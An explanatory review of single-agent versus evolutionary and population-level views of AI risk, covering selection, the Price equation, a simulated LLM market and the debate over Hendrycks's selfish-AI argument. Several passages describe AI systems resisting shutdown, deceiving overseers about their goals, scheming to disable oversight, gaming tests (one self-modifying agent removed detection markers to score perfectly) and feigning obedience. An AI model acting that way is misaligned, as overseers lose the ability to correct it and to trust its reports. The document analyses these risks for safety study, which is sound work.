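# What evolutionary and population-level views of AI revealed that single-agent views missed

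## The single-agent view of AI risk and the population view

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most researchers study one system at a time. They ask what the system is trying to do, whether that matches what people want from it, and whether the people in charge could notice and correct a mismatch. A smaller group studies the whole population of AI systems. Many developers release systems, and customers and rivals keep some in use, copy others and drop the rest. These researchers try to explain which kinds of system are common, and why.

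In this report, the *single-agent framing*, or single-agent view, is analysis that treats one AI system, its goals and its overseer as the thing to make safe. The *population view* is analysis that seeks to explain many AI systems and how their mix changes over time.

A hypothetical company wants to buy an AI agent that finds suppliers, negotiates prices and places orders without a person approving each step, and several vendors sell one. Someone with the single-agent view would ask whether the agent the company picks is honest, including whether it reports the quotes it really received and would admit to a bad purchase. Someone with the population view would ask which kinds of agents buyers pick across the whole market, and what traits those agents share that no buyer asked for.

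### One system, its goals and its overseer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended two claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), one of the standard statements of the single-agent view. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent values for its own sake. A brilliant system might care only about calculating the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is the plainest example, because an agent that still exists can keep working on its goal. This gives it a reason to resist shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. It has a similar reason to stop people from rewriting its goals. It also has a reason to gather energy, matter and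 computing time, because they help with nearly everything. Bostrom credited the pioneering work on this idea to Stephen Omohundro, who had written about "basic drives" in advanced AI in 2008.

Suppose that training has left the purchasing agent with the goal of maximising recorded savings, when the company wanted it to buy well. The agent would achieve its goal better by keeping its contract, gaining access to more accounts, and steering the manager away from costs that the records leave out. Being candid about its goal would only get it replaced. Thorstad (2026) concedes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents with bad goals may have incentives to deceive people about them, which makes the goals harder to detect. This is why single-agent work emphasises oversight, meaning that humans check what AI systems do and can correct or stop them.

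Getting from there to a catastrophe takes further premises, which Tarsney (2025) lays out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*: agents tend to seek power by default, developers cannot be very confident before release that training has removed this tendency, and a system with superhuman abilities that wants power is a danger to everyone. Thorstad disputes the reasoning behind the first premise. He argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals, let alone pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

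Tarsney used a formal model to test how much of the claim holds. He assumed an agent that maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probability) and gave it a randomly drawn set of final goals, with no outcome favoured in advance, to represent ignorance of its goals. Power is a convergent goal in this model. But in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, so the result often predicts little. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The central argument of the single-agent view is therefore disputed even among people who think about single agents.

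Much practical work aims at a narrower property. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) called an AI system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later called this, more specifically, *intent alignment* in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition covers the system's motive but not its knowledge or skill. A system that buys apples because it believes the operator likes them is still aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. An aligned system can also misread an instruction, miss a side effect, or even build a second AI system that is not aligned. But a purchasing agent that hides a supplier's commission is not aligned, even if it orders the right grade of steel.

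The usual safety methods fit the single-agent view. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) list several, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (people compare a model's outputs, and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer) and monitoring a model's written reasoning. They say researchers developed most such methods with a single powerful system in mind. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) similarly describe current practice as one model responding to one user under stable oversight. Both groups are arguing for an alternative, so neither account is neutral.

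### When the mix changes and the agents do not

Suppose the purchasing market described earlier contains two kinds of agent. Careful agents write down a reason for every order. Terse agents skip the record and cost less to run. Both follow their instructions, and neither lies. At the start, one agent in ten is terse. Managers compare bills but seldom read records, so each year the ratio of terse agents to careful ones grows by half. After five years, terse agents make up about 46% of the market.

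No agent has changed its behaviour in that time, so a test of any one of them would give the same result in the fifth year as in the first. Yet when a fraud or a shortage comes, investigators can reconstruct far less of what the market bought and why. The managers' habit of comparing bills is an example of *selection pressure*, which is anything that makes systems with one trait spread more than systems without it. *Fitness* is how much people or other systems copy, keep using or imitate a system or trait, and it does not imply that the system is good.

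In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a small market of large language models (LLMs), the AI models that produce text. Its twenty agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given before a task. Each round, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and text was free. In the other, mistakes were free and each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it with a new agent. The new agent's prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The researchers ran each market ten times, for 25 rounds each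 time. They did not tell the agents the payment rule or give them any feedback.

Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market where mistakes cost money. In the market where text cost money, it fell from 37% to 10%, and average output shrank from 309 tokens to 160. Accuracy had no price in that second market, but a model that writes out less of its working gets more long sums wrong, so selection for brevity lowered accuracy too. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent. In a control that removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with ten runs the change was not statistically significant. Because accuracy did not fall in the control, the rewording of prompts probably does not explain the fall in the second market.

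The researchers wrote the inheritance rule for this demonstration themselves, and they picked arithmetic because the link between written working and accuracy was already well known. The demonstration shows that a payment rule can push a population towards a fault that nobody wanted, but not how often this happens in real markets. A buyer who gave any one of the final agents a few sums would have spotted the fault at once, but could not have learned from that agent why nearly all of its competitors had the same fault.

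### Three versions of the population view

Among writers who take the population view, some study what spreads (the *evolutionary* version), some study what the parts do (the *service-based* version), and others study what the whole does (the *ecosystem* or *process-based* version).

The evolutionary version is the oldest. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts how the English writer Samuel Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* in New Zealand and wrote about it for The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius", Butler (1863) proposed that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. He thought watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. He expected people to eventually become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he proposed destroying every machine at once. He also noticed the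 analogy's weak point, that machines depended on people to reproduce.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also assumes that humans will, at least at first, decide which AI systems get computing power and so which lineages grow. Modern writers ask whether AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions (variation, inheritance and differing rates of spread, which together suffice for evolution by natural selection). When customers buy AI systems, the evolutionary question is which traits lead them to renew.

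In the service-based version, the company would rent separate services to search for suppliers, read contracts and pay invoices, rather than buy one all-purpose purchasing agent. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model describes advanced AI in this way, as many task-bounded services. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. A coordinating agent assigns the search for filings to one agent, the extraction of figures to another and the analysis to a third that can run code, then combines the results. No agent in the group could have written the report alone. They suggest that general intelligence might first appear in a network like this, possibly without anyone recognising it at once, because there would be no single system to test. The safety questions are then about what each service may do and who connects them.

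The ecosystem version deals with outcomes that no single agent produces. Suppose every company's purchasing agent is honest and competent, and all of them consult the same ranking of suppliers. When a factory closes, they all move their orders within the hour to the next supplier on the list, which cannot handle them. Bisconti and colleagues make the general claim that a system can be misaligned even if all its parts are aligned. They present their framework as conceptual and leave the experiments for later. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the same claim about collectives of safe agents. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for the causes at the points where one agent's output becomes another's input. This version also includes Andrew Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, which continue regardless of which agents carry out their parts.

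These boundaries are not strict. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), from the company NTT Research, distinguishes the safety of a fixed population of interacting agents from what it calls ecological safety, which concerns populations whose size changes. The run on the second supplier could happen among a fixed set of agents, but the spread of terse agents requires a population that changes.

Butler's letter appeared on 13 June 1863. Drexler published his model in 2019. Andrew Critch and David Krueger published a report on delegation to AI systems in 2020, and Critch published his account of agent-agnostic processes in 2021. Dan Hendrycks published a paper on natural selection among AI systems in 2023. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, came out in February 2025, and the papers by Tomašev and colleagues and by Bisconti and colleagues followed in December. *Institutional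 AI* dates from January 2026, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* and *Agentic Microphysics* from April, *Ecology of AI Agents* and the simulated market from October, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* from November.

### Three tests for a revealed risk

A new vocabulary can make an old worry look like a discovery. The tests below are this reference's own and have no standing in the field. A view has revealed a risk if:

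1. the risk remains when every system does what its operator intends;
2. earlier single-agent work had not described the risk, or had given it little weight;
3. seeing the risk changes what one would measure or do.

The condition about intended behaviour is stricter than intent alignment, because an aligned system can still make mistakes and this condition excludes them too. It also excludes the purchasing agent that hides a commission, however many companies use it. Hammond and colleagues use a similar rule, leaving out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. Unlike this condition, their rule would still include a conspiracy among disobedient agents.

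In one of their own experiments, two models came close to passing individually but failed together. They trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, under which drivers pull to the left. When the two models met in simulated scenes, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained versions. Each model followed the convention it had learned, but it is arguable whether it did what the operator intended, since the operator presumably also wanted the ambulance to get through.

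It is hard to settle whether earlier single-agent work overlooked competition between AIs. Bostrom's 2012 paper acknowledged that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources, and that strategic considerations complicate his argument in ways not yet fully understood. A critic can read this as proof that single-agent writers knew about the problem, or that they gave it only brief attention. Hammond and colleagues think that researchers have systematically underappreciated multi-agent risks, partly because even one advanced system presents so many unsolved problems.

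The condition about measurement and action rules out population views that only redescribe the problem. If a population view led the company to run the same honesty test on the same agent, it would have added nothing. But someone worried about terse agents would count how many firms use each kind of agent and find out what decides renewals, and might press for a rule that every purchasing contract must require records. *Ecology of AI Agents* gives a more technical example. Red teaming, in which testers attack or provoke a system to find its weaknesses, cannot show that a large population is safe when the testers have examined only a small group. The paper proposes deploying larger and larger populations in controlled environments and measuring how their combined hacking ability grows with their number.

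## How selection acts on AI systems

Terse agents took over nearly half of the imagined purchasing market because the market met the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: it held more than one kind of agent, each year's agents resembled the last year's, and one kind grew faster. None of these conditions requires genes. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development meets all three. He also argued that selection will favour selfish systems, but this does not follow from the conditions alone.

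### Variation, inheritance and differing rates of spread

AI systems vary in their weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A developer can fine-tune one model into many versions by training it further on narrower tasks. Two companies can give the same version different prompts, tools, permissions or memory, and vendors sell the results as product lines at different prices. Selection can act on even small differences. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market differed only in their prompts, and selection still changed their accuracy sharply.

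Hendrycks expects this variety to last, because armies, companies and private users want different things from AI, and because several different models together usually make fewer mistakes than one. He also describes a scenario, which he calls highly improbable, in which the variety ends. A fictional laboratory called OpenMind discovers a general-purpose algorithm and sells it at a reasonable price, so others have little reason to build their own. The laboratory's intentions then shape most advanced AI, leaving little variation for selection to act on.

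AI systems can inherit traits far more exactly than animals do, because copying a model's weights passes on everything the model has learned. A developer who trains a new model from scratch still passes on a good deal by reusing the architecture (the network's layout), data and training exercises that worked last time. Imitating a rival is a looser kind of inheritance. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which lost users of its Internet Explorer browser and later built its next browser, Edge, on the technology underneath Google's Chrome. He counts all of these as inheritance because the argument only needs later systems to resemble earlier ones. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, add that design determines how faithfully AI behaviour passes to the next generation, which they define as one cycle of training and deployment lasting three months to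 a year.

Some systems must also spread faster than others. A system can spread because it is useful, or because it seems useful to buyers who cannot check its work. Hammond and colleagues warn against equating selection pressure with competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing is able to adapt. For example, two vendors that sell identical agents may compete fiercely on price, but the mix of agents stays the same when customers switch between them.

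Hammond and colleagues also separate selection for dispositions from selection for capabilities. Skipping records is a disposition, and negotiating skill is a capability. A buyer who pays for the skill may also get the habit if the same agents have both. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's stricter version of Lewontin's conditions, which requires the trait itself to help cause the difference in spread. A habit that spreads only because it accompanies a skill fails that requirement. In most runs of the simulated market, one founder's descendants took over completely, so any quirk of that founder's prompt that survived the rewording would have spread too, whether or not it increased earnings.

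### Selection in training, in the laboratory, in the market and among firms

The software that trains a model uses gradient descent. It measures the model's error on a batch of examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats. This strengthens the parts of the model that produce rewarded behaviour, though it is not strictly selection among models, because there is only one model and it keeps changing. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris based their 2025 "behavioral selection model" on this strengthening.

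In the behavioral selection model, the things that compete are *cognitive patterns*, meaning whatever inside an AI drives its choices. The central question, according to the later post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, is which patterns act during training in ways that give those same patterns influence once the AI is in use. Several kinds of pattern can do this. A *fitness-seeker* wants that influence, or something close to it such as reward, for its own sake. A *schemer* wants it as a means to some long-term goal, which could be almost anything. A *kludge* is a bundle of habits that happened to be rewarded in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the known tests.

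All three do whatever training rewards, so they behave alike during training. Their behaviour can differ afterwards, when a schemer might try to disable oversight and a kludge would probably not manage anything so unfamiliar. Selection on behaviour therefore narrows down the possible motives but doesn't determine which one an AI has. The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out the spread of ideas among AIs after release and an AI's reflection on its own motives, which might turn out to be the main influence on them.

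At the next level, a developer can train several candidates, compare their test scores, release the best and build the next model on it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* describes one system that automates this, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code, evaluate the modified versions and keep the successful changes for later generations. Customers select again when they renew one product and cancel another, and what they have favoured will become clear from later evidence. Finally, selection acts on firms. If a vendor goes bankrupt, its agents may disappear even if their users liked them, unless another firm buys or copies them.

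Selection can favour a trait at one level and work against it at another, so anyone who says that "selection favours" a trait has to specify the level. Suppose training rewards a purchasing agent for completed orders, the laboratory releases the candidate that scores best on a negotiation test, and managers renew whichever agent costs least to run. The laboratory might release an agent that keeps careful records, but managers might not renew it because it costs more to run. If a fraud later ruins the vendors whose agents kept no records, only the vendors with careful agents will remain.

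### The Price equation

George Price, an American scientist who worked on evolutionary theory in London, published an equation in 1970 that keeps these effects apart. It gives the change in a population's average trait from one round to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait's value in one system, and z̄ is its average over the population. A system's fitness, w, is the number of successors it has in the next round, and w̄ is the average fitness. Δz is the difference between a system's trait and its successors' trait, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average trait. E means the average over the population. Cov(w,z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when systems with more of the trait tend to spread faster and negative when they tend to spread more slowly.

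The part with the covariance is the *selection term*, which measures the effect of some systems spreading faster than others. The rest is the *transmission term*, which measures changes between systems and their successors.

Suppose a market has three equally common types of agent that differ in how many of their actions humans review. Types that get less review are cheaper and grow faster.

| Share of actions that humans review | Growth factor per round | Share of market before | Share of market after |
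|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 1.4 | 33.3% | 38.9% |

Average review starts at 50% and average growth is 1.2. The 90% type is 40 points above average in review and 0.2 below average in growth, so its product is −8. The 10% type is 40 points below average in review and 0.2 above average in growth, so its product is also −8. The 50% type is average in both, so its product is 0. The covariance is the average of the three products, about −5.3, and dividing it by 1.2 gives a selection term of about −4.4. Average review therefore falls to about 45.6%, even though no type changed. A second round with the same growth rates would lower it to about 41.3%.

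If developers now add 5 points of review to every type each round, the transmission term becomes +5. The growth factors don't change, so the selection term is still −4.4, and the average rises to about 50.6%. Adding 4.4 points instead would hold the average steady.

Both versions of the example meet Lewontin's conditions, yet average review falls in one and rises in the other. Hendrycks writes that the conditions turn AI risk into "a question of degree". The example suggests that they also leave the direction of change open. The Price equation alone cannot predict that direction, because it is an identity that holds for any population. Predicting it requires knowing how fast each type grows and how much developers change each type. If the added review also slowed a type's growth, for instance, the selection term would change too.

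The equation also shows how levels interact. Suppose two vendors are equally large, and on average 60% of agent actions are reviewed at the first and 40% at the second. Over a year the first vendor grows by half and the second does not grow. Customers of both shift towards cheaper agents, which are reviewed less, so each vendor's average drops by 10 points. Selection among vendors adds 2 points to the overall average, but because of the drop within each vendor, it still falls from 50% to 42%. At the level of vendors, that drop appears in the transmission term, although it results from customers' selection among products. A regulator who saw only that the first vendor was growing faster would wrongly conclude that review was becoming more common.

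### Borrowing, leaps and foresight

AI developers constantly borrow from each other, whereas animal lineages mostly stay separate once they have split. A trait can therefore succeed even if its inventor does not. Chrome's technology spread when Microsoft adopted it for Edge, which competes with Chrome. Similarly, a vendor could invent a good method for recording an agent's decisions and go bankrupt, while every rival's product continues to use the method. A researcher who followed only the vendor's models would wrongly conclude that selection had eliminated it. Price's equation still applies when developers borrow, because it needs only some link between earlier and later systems, but the researcher has to decide whether to count firms, models or features.

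Large designed leaps are a harder problem for the analogy. Hendrycks replies that fast development packs many iterations into a short time, each still resembling the last. That reply works when a leap consists of many small steps, but less well when a team starts again with a different method. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect and searched 200 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and taught itself by playing. An observer who had studied twenty years of selection among programs like Deep Blue would have learned very little about how AlphaZero chose its moves. In Price's equation, Δz can be so large that the selection term hardly matters.

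Mutations in DNA are random and roughly reversible, so a biological population wanders among nearby forms. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* instead models possible AI designs as a branching tree, where current AIs design their descendants and no path leads back. Ronald Fisher's well-known theorem in biology describes when average fitness rises under natural selection, but in the tree model, average fitness need not rise without further assumptions.

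Developers also have foresight, which a gene pool lacks. They can see that terse agents are spreading, work out why, and change the agents or the contract before the next round. Godfrey-Smith's stricter conditions require a population to retain its variation "without developmental bias", which roughly means that nothing pushes successors in a particular direction. Deliberate improvement does push them, so AI development often meets the loose conditions but fails the strict ones.

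Hendrycks answers that the people who choose AI systems are less free than they appear. When a developer drops a safety feature to keep up with rivals, he thinks the decision is largely the result of competition. He therefore sees little use in separating artificial selection, in which people breed for what they want, from natural selection, and he suggests that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. This argument has some merit, and it explains why good intentions in one laboratory may not change the market. But the definition is broad enough to cover both a market where buyers reward honest agents and one where they reward ruthless agents, so we can't infer from it which kind buyers reward.

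### Cowen's objection and two formal models

The economist Tyler Cowen pressed that point in April 2023 in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He asked why Hendrycks had offered a string of verbal arguments for such an extreme conclusion when evolutionary biology and economics are full of models. Cowen wanted any model to include two facts. The first is that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some may want ruthless agents, but most employers do not look for ruthless assistants. The second is that people can use the contracts studied in principal-agent economics, in which an employer ties pay to results. An AI that shirked completely would lose its funding, which is itself a form of selection.

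Hendrycks partly anticipated the remark about pleasing people, since his list of traits that spread begins with being useful and goes on to merely appearing useful. But he had no way to calculate which would spread more. Cowen's contracts have a separate problem, because pay motivates an AI only if the AI wants what the contract offers.

More than three years later, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, put part of the evolutionary argument into mathematics. The paper cites neither Hendrycks nor Cowen, so it is not a reply to them, but it does formalise learning and design, which the simple Darwinian picture omits. Each generation, the environment is in one of two states, and each individual picks one of two actions. Those whose action suits the state leave m offspring, and the others leave none. Let p be the probability of the first state and f the share of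 a lineage that picks the action suited to it. The lineage's expected growth, in logarithms because growth compounds, is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p. A lineage that always bet on the more likely state would die out the first time the other occurred.

Lo and Zhao then changed p from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 had the new best behaviour, and the rest had the old one. Under *Darwinian* evolution no lineage changes its behaviour, so the rare lineage has to outgrow the common one. Under *Lamarckian* evolution members of the common lineage also learn and pass on what they learn, which closes a tenth of the gap to the best behaviour each generation. Under *agent-directed* evolution the common lineage first produces variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. An outside evaluator then picks the best variant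 for further learning.

Averaged over 200,000 simulated histories, the Darwinian population needed about 145 generations to recover 99% of the lost growth. The Lamarckian population needed 22, and the agent-directed one needed 6.2 when it produced one variant per generation and 3.9 when it produced ten. But when learning closed only 1% of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution took 223 generations, longer than selection alone. Slow learning weakens selection by narrowing the rare lineage's advantage, but it improves the common lineage only slowly.

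The paper's main safety result is that when the evaluator has the wrong target, the lineage improves just as quickly by the evaluator's measure but settles on the wrong behaviour. Producing more variants only gets it there sooner. Something similar happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one descendant agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect made-up tool use, without fixing the underlying fault.

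In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the error because the lineage with the right behaviour still leaves more offspring, but this can be very slow. If the right value is 0.60 and the evaluator aims for 0.55, the correct lineage has an advantage of about half a percent per generation under the paper's formula. Starting from one in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population.

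Even this slow rescue depends on the assumption that what spreads best is also what the developers intended, because the model represents both with one number, p. In the purchasing market the two differ, since managers who compare only bills reward terseness. Selection there would remove the behaviour the developers wanted, however good their evaluator was. The model also does not allow either lineage to copy the other.

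The companion paper on coexistence comes closer to what Cowen asked for, because in its model human responses affect which AIs multiply. An AI instance can spend a fraction c of its resources on helping people or put everything into its own replication. Occasionally a shock hits every instance of a lineage at once, and people help restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If people cannot or do not tell the two apart, s is one half and selection favours no helping at all. Helpful AIs might make humanity richer and better able to support AI in general, but every lineage would share that benefit while only the helpful ones gave up resources to provide it.

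If people also reward AIs in normal times, and those rewards favour helpful instances by enough to offset c, selection favours helping all the time. Without such rewards, helping can still spread as insurance against shocks, but selection favours it at most p/c of the time, where p is now the chance of a shock. If shocks come in 2% of cycles and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, that limit is 20%, even if people never make a mistake and the AIs cannot restore themselves. If people do make mistakes, the paper's formula gives a threshold for s of about 86%, below which selection again favours no helping.

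This supports Cowen's hunch that human preferences belong in the model, but with a condition he did not state. People have to identify helpful AIs and reward them more than the rest, not just like them. Neither paper examines his contracts, in which an AI would weigh pay against effort. In Lo and Zhao's model, rewards change which lineages grow without any AI needing to understand why.

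## Whether selection makes AI systems selfish

In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AIs can multiply if people recognise them and reward them more than other AIs. Hendrycks expects selfish AIs to multiply instead. Later writers on this question mostly start from his argument, including both sides of a 2026 exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

### Hendrycks's argument

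Hendrycks argues from two premises:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

A selfish system, in his sense, behaves in ways that increase its own spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a cattle parasite that first infects an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke doesn't plan this, but flukes that do it leave more descendants. Another example is male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would spread less than the genes of more violent lions.

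The conclusion is about the most influential AI systems, so building one safe AI would not refute it. Hendrycks grants that some developers may build altruistic systems, but he expects others to build less altruistic systems that will outcompete the altruistic ones.

He bases the first premise on Lewontin's conditions and on competitive pressure, which he thinks leaves developers little choice. He also describes a feedback loop. Selfish systems might persuade their overseers that an off switch makes the systems less reliable, or become so entangled in power grids and finance that nobody dares to turn them off. People would then have less control over the next generation of AIs, and selection would act more freely on it.

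To support the second premise, Hendrycks needs a reason to think that what holds for flukes and lions will also hold for software that companies buy. His main reason is that constraints cost money. He imagines some companies telling their agents never to break the law, and less responsible companies telling theirs not to get caught. An agent with the weaker rule can do everything the other can, and can also break the law when it expects not to be caught.

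Suppose a strict AI purchasing agent never breaks the law, and an equally skilled but lax one breaks it whenever the profit exceeds the expected fine. In most months no such opportunity comes up, and they earn the same. Then a supplier proposes an illegal price-fixing deal that would earn $60,000 in profit, with a 10% chance of a $400,000 fine. The expected fine is $40,000, so the lax agent accepts and gains $20,000 on average. If the chance of a fine were 20%, the expected fine would be $80,000, so the lax agent would refuse and earn as much as the strict one. On average the lax agent never does worse and sometimes does better, so companies that choose agents only by earnings will gradually shift to lax ones.

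This reasoning treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed. If suppliers know that an agent will cheat them whenever cheating is safe, they may charge it more or refuse to deal with it, and an insurer may not cover it. Once these losses exceed the gains from cheating, the strict agent spreads instead. Hendrycks's step is therefore strongest where outsiders cannot tell the two agents apart.

Another of his mechanisms doesn't require lawbreaking. If a company uses two AI systems, one easy to deactivate and the other tightly integrated into its daily work, it is more likely to drop the first and keep the second. This could happen even if neither system had any preference about survival and the company's managers made every decision themselves.

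However, Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. He says that an AI which automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly, even without intent. By that standard, an invoice-processing program can be selfish, though it has no motives. Yet his conclusion that selfish AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans" is a claim about motives. Evidence that selection favours systems which displace people does not show that it favours systems which are hostile or indifferent to them.

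### Reciprocity, kinship and group selection

Animals also cooperate. Vampire bats, for example, feed blood to hungry group members. Hendrycks reviews the main mechanisms biologists use to explain such behaviour and argues that they would not protect humans from AIs.

Direct reciprocity means helping someone who will probably return the favour. Indirect reciprocity means helping in order to earn a reputation that brings help from others. Both benefit the helper only if the other side has something to offer. Hendrycks thinks that reciprocity might work with AIs about as capable as people, but that far more capable AIs would gain little from us, much as people rarely cooperate with ravens. Such AIs might still reciprocate with one another.

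Kin selection explains help between relatives. The biologist William Hamilton's rule says that selection favours a helpful act when

rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, roughly the extra chance that the recipient carries the same gene. For full siblings r is one half. If helping costs one offspring and gives a sibling three, then rB is 1.5, and the habit of helping can spread. Between a person and an AI, r is about zero, so even an enormous benefit to the person counts for nothing. Between two copies of the same model, r could be close to 1, and selection could favour almost any act that helps the other copy more than it costs. Hendrycks writes the inequality the wrong way round, but the correct version supports him. He expects kin selection to make AIs favour each other over people.

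Group selection can favour individuals who make sacrifices for their group, if groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. For this to favour AIs that cooperate with humans, mixed groups of humans and AIs would have to outcompete groups made up only of AIs. Hendrycks doubts that they could once humans no longer contribute anything. Group selection can also make relations between groups worse. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop but attack other troops without mercy.

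He also argues against relying on very intelligent AIs to simply become moral. That would work only if moral truths exist, reason can find them, they are good for humans, and AIs act on them. He thinks it would be folly to bet humanity's future on all of this being true. He puts more hope in good training incentives, something like a conscience inside each AI, and institutions that restrain AIs.

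The arguments about reciprocity and groups describe a late stage, when people have little left to offer AI systems. At present, people supply the chips and electricity and decide which systems to copy, so they can do a great deal for an AI's fitness. Selection can favor pleasing people even without close kinship, as it has in dogs that please their owners, which have done very well.

### Dogs, breeders and blind selection

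*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, is the best-developed reply to Hendrycks and uses dogs as a central example. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that we can infer much from this about the traits AI will have.

Boudry and Friederich use Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which ranks evolving populations from clear cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones. A population is more clearly Darwinian if copying is accurate but not perfect, if small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and if success depends on the individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply but do not mutate. AI development also looks marginal in several ways, including the borrowing between lineages and the large designed leaps described earlier. They think the most important difference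 is that intelligent people direct the process. People both design new variants and choose among them, and the choosing matters more.

Domestication shows that selection does not always produce selfishness. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if its kind has escaped that control. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. This process fully satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but it has produced something close to the opposite of selfishness. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and bred those instead, so the outcome of domestication depends on what the breeder wants.

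Boudry and Friederich therefore argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses the minimal sense, which includes breeding, to argue that natural selection will shape AI, but his evidence that it produces selfishness comes from wild animals that evolved under blind selection, which nobody directed. These premises support his conclusion only if "natural selection" means the same thing in both.

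The charge seems right about the argument as Hendrycks states it. He could repair it by showing that competition makes human selection behave like blind selection, and he tries to do this by claiming that developers have little real choice. Boudry and Friederich reply that markets select for whatever customers, regulators and courts reward, which in aviation and nuclear power included safety. They conclude that nobody has yet made a compelling case that a competitive market will produce selfish AIs, though they don't claim to have shown that it won't.

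Boudry and Friederich mention a distinction of Darwin's that also complicates the analogy with breeding, but they make little use of it. In methodical selection a breeder works towards a chosen result, whereas in *unconscious selection* people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. The managers in the purchasing market were unconscious selectors. They controlled every renewal but still filled the market with agents that kept no records. Arguably those agents were selfish in Hendrycks's broad sense, because they spread by skipping work that somebody else would later need.

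Boudry and Friederich would probably call that description gratuitous. One could equally say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate people by producing floppy ears, but it is simpler to say that people like floppy ears. No manager liked missing records, however. Human control of reproduction does not guarantee that people get the traits they want, so explaining why missing records became common requires looking at what made some agents spread faster than others. An explanation based only on the managers' wishes would be misleading.

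### Whether deception assumes what it should explain

Hendrycks considers it possible that a selfish AI would understand that people discard selfish AIs and pretend to be obedient, so that people keep it by mistake. Boudry and Friederich agree that such an agent could subvert its own domestication, but they object that the story is nearly circular. An AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, and the argument was supposed to explain how selfishness arises. They add that in a truly Darwinian story, deception would have to build up over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without designers ever managing to select against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

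The circularity charge works against the claim that selection alone creates a scheming AI. It is weaker against the claim that selection makes a rare trait common, because selection always depends on something else to produce variants. Training might produce a few such variants, since AIs with quite different motives pass the same training in the behavioral selection model from the previous section. Boudry and Friederich set aside another possible source, instrumental convergence, as outside the scope of their paper.

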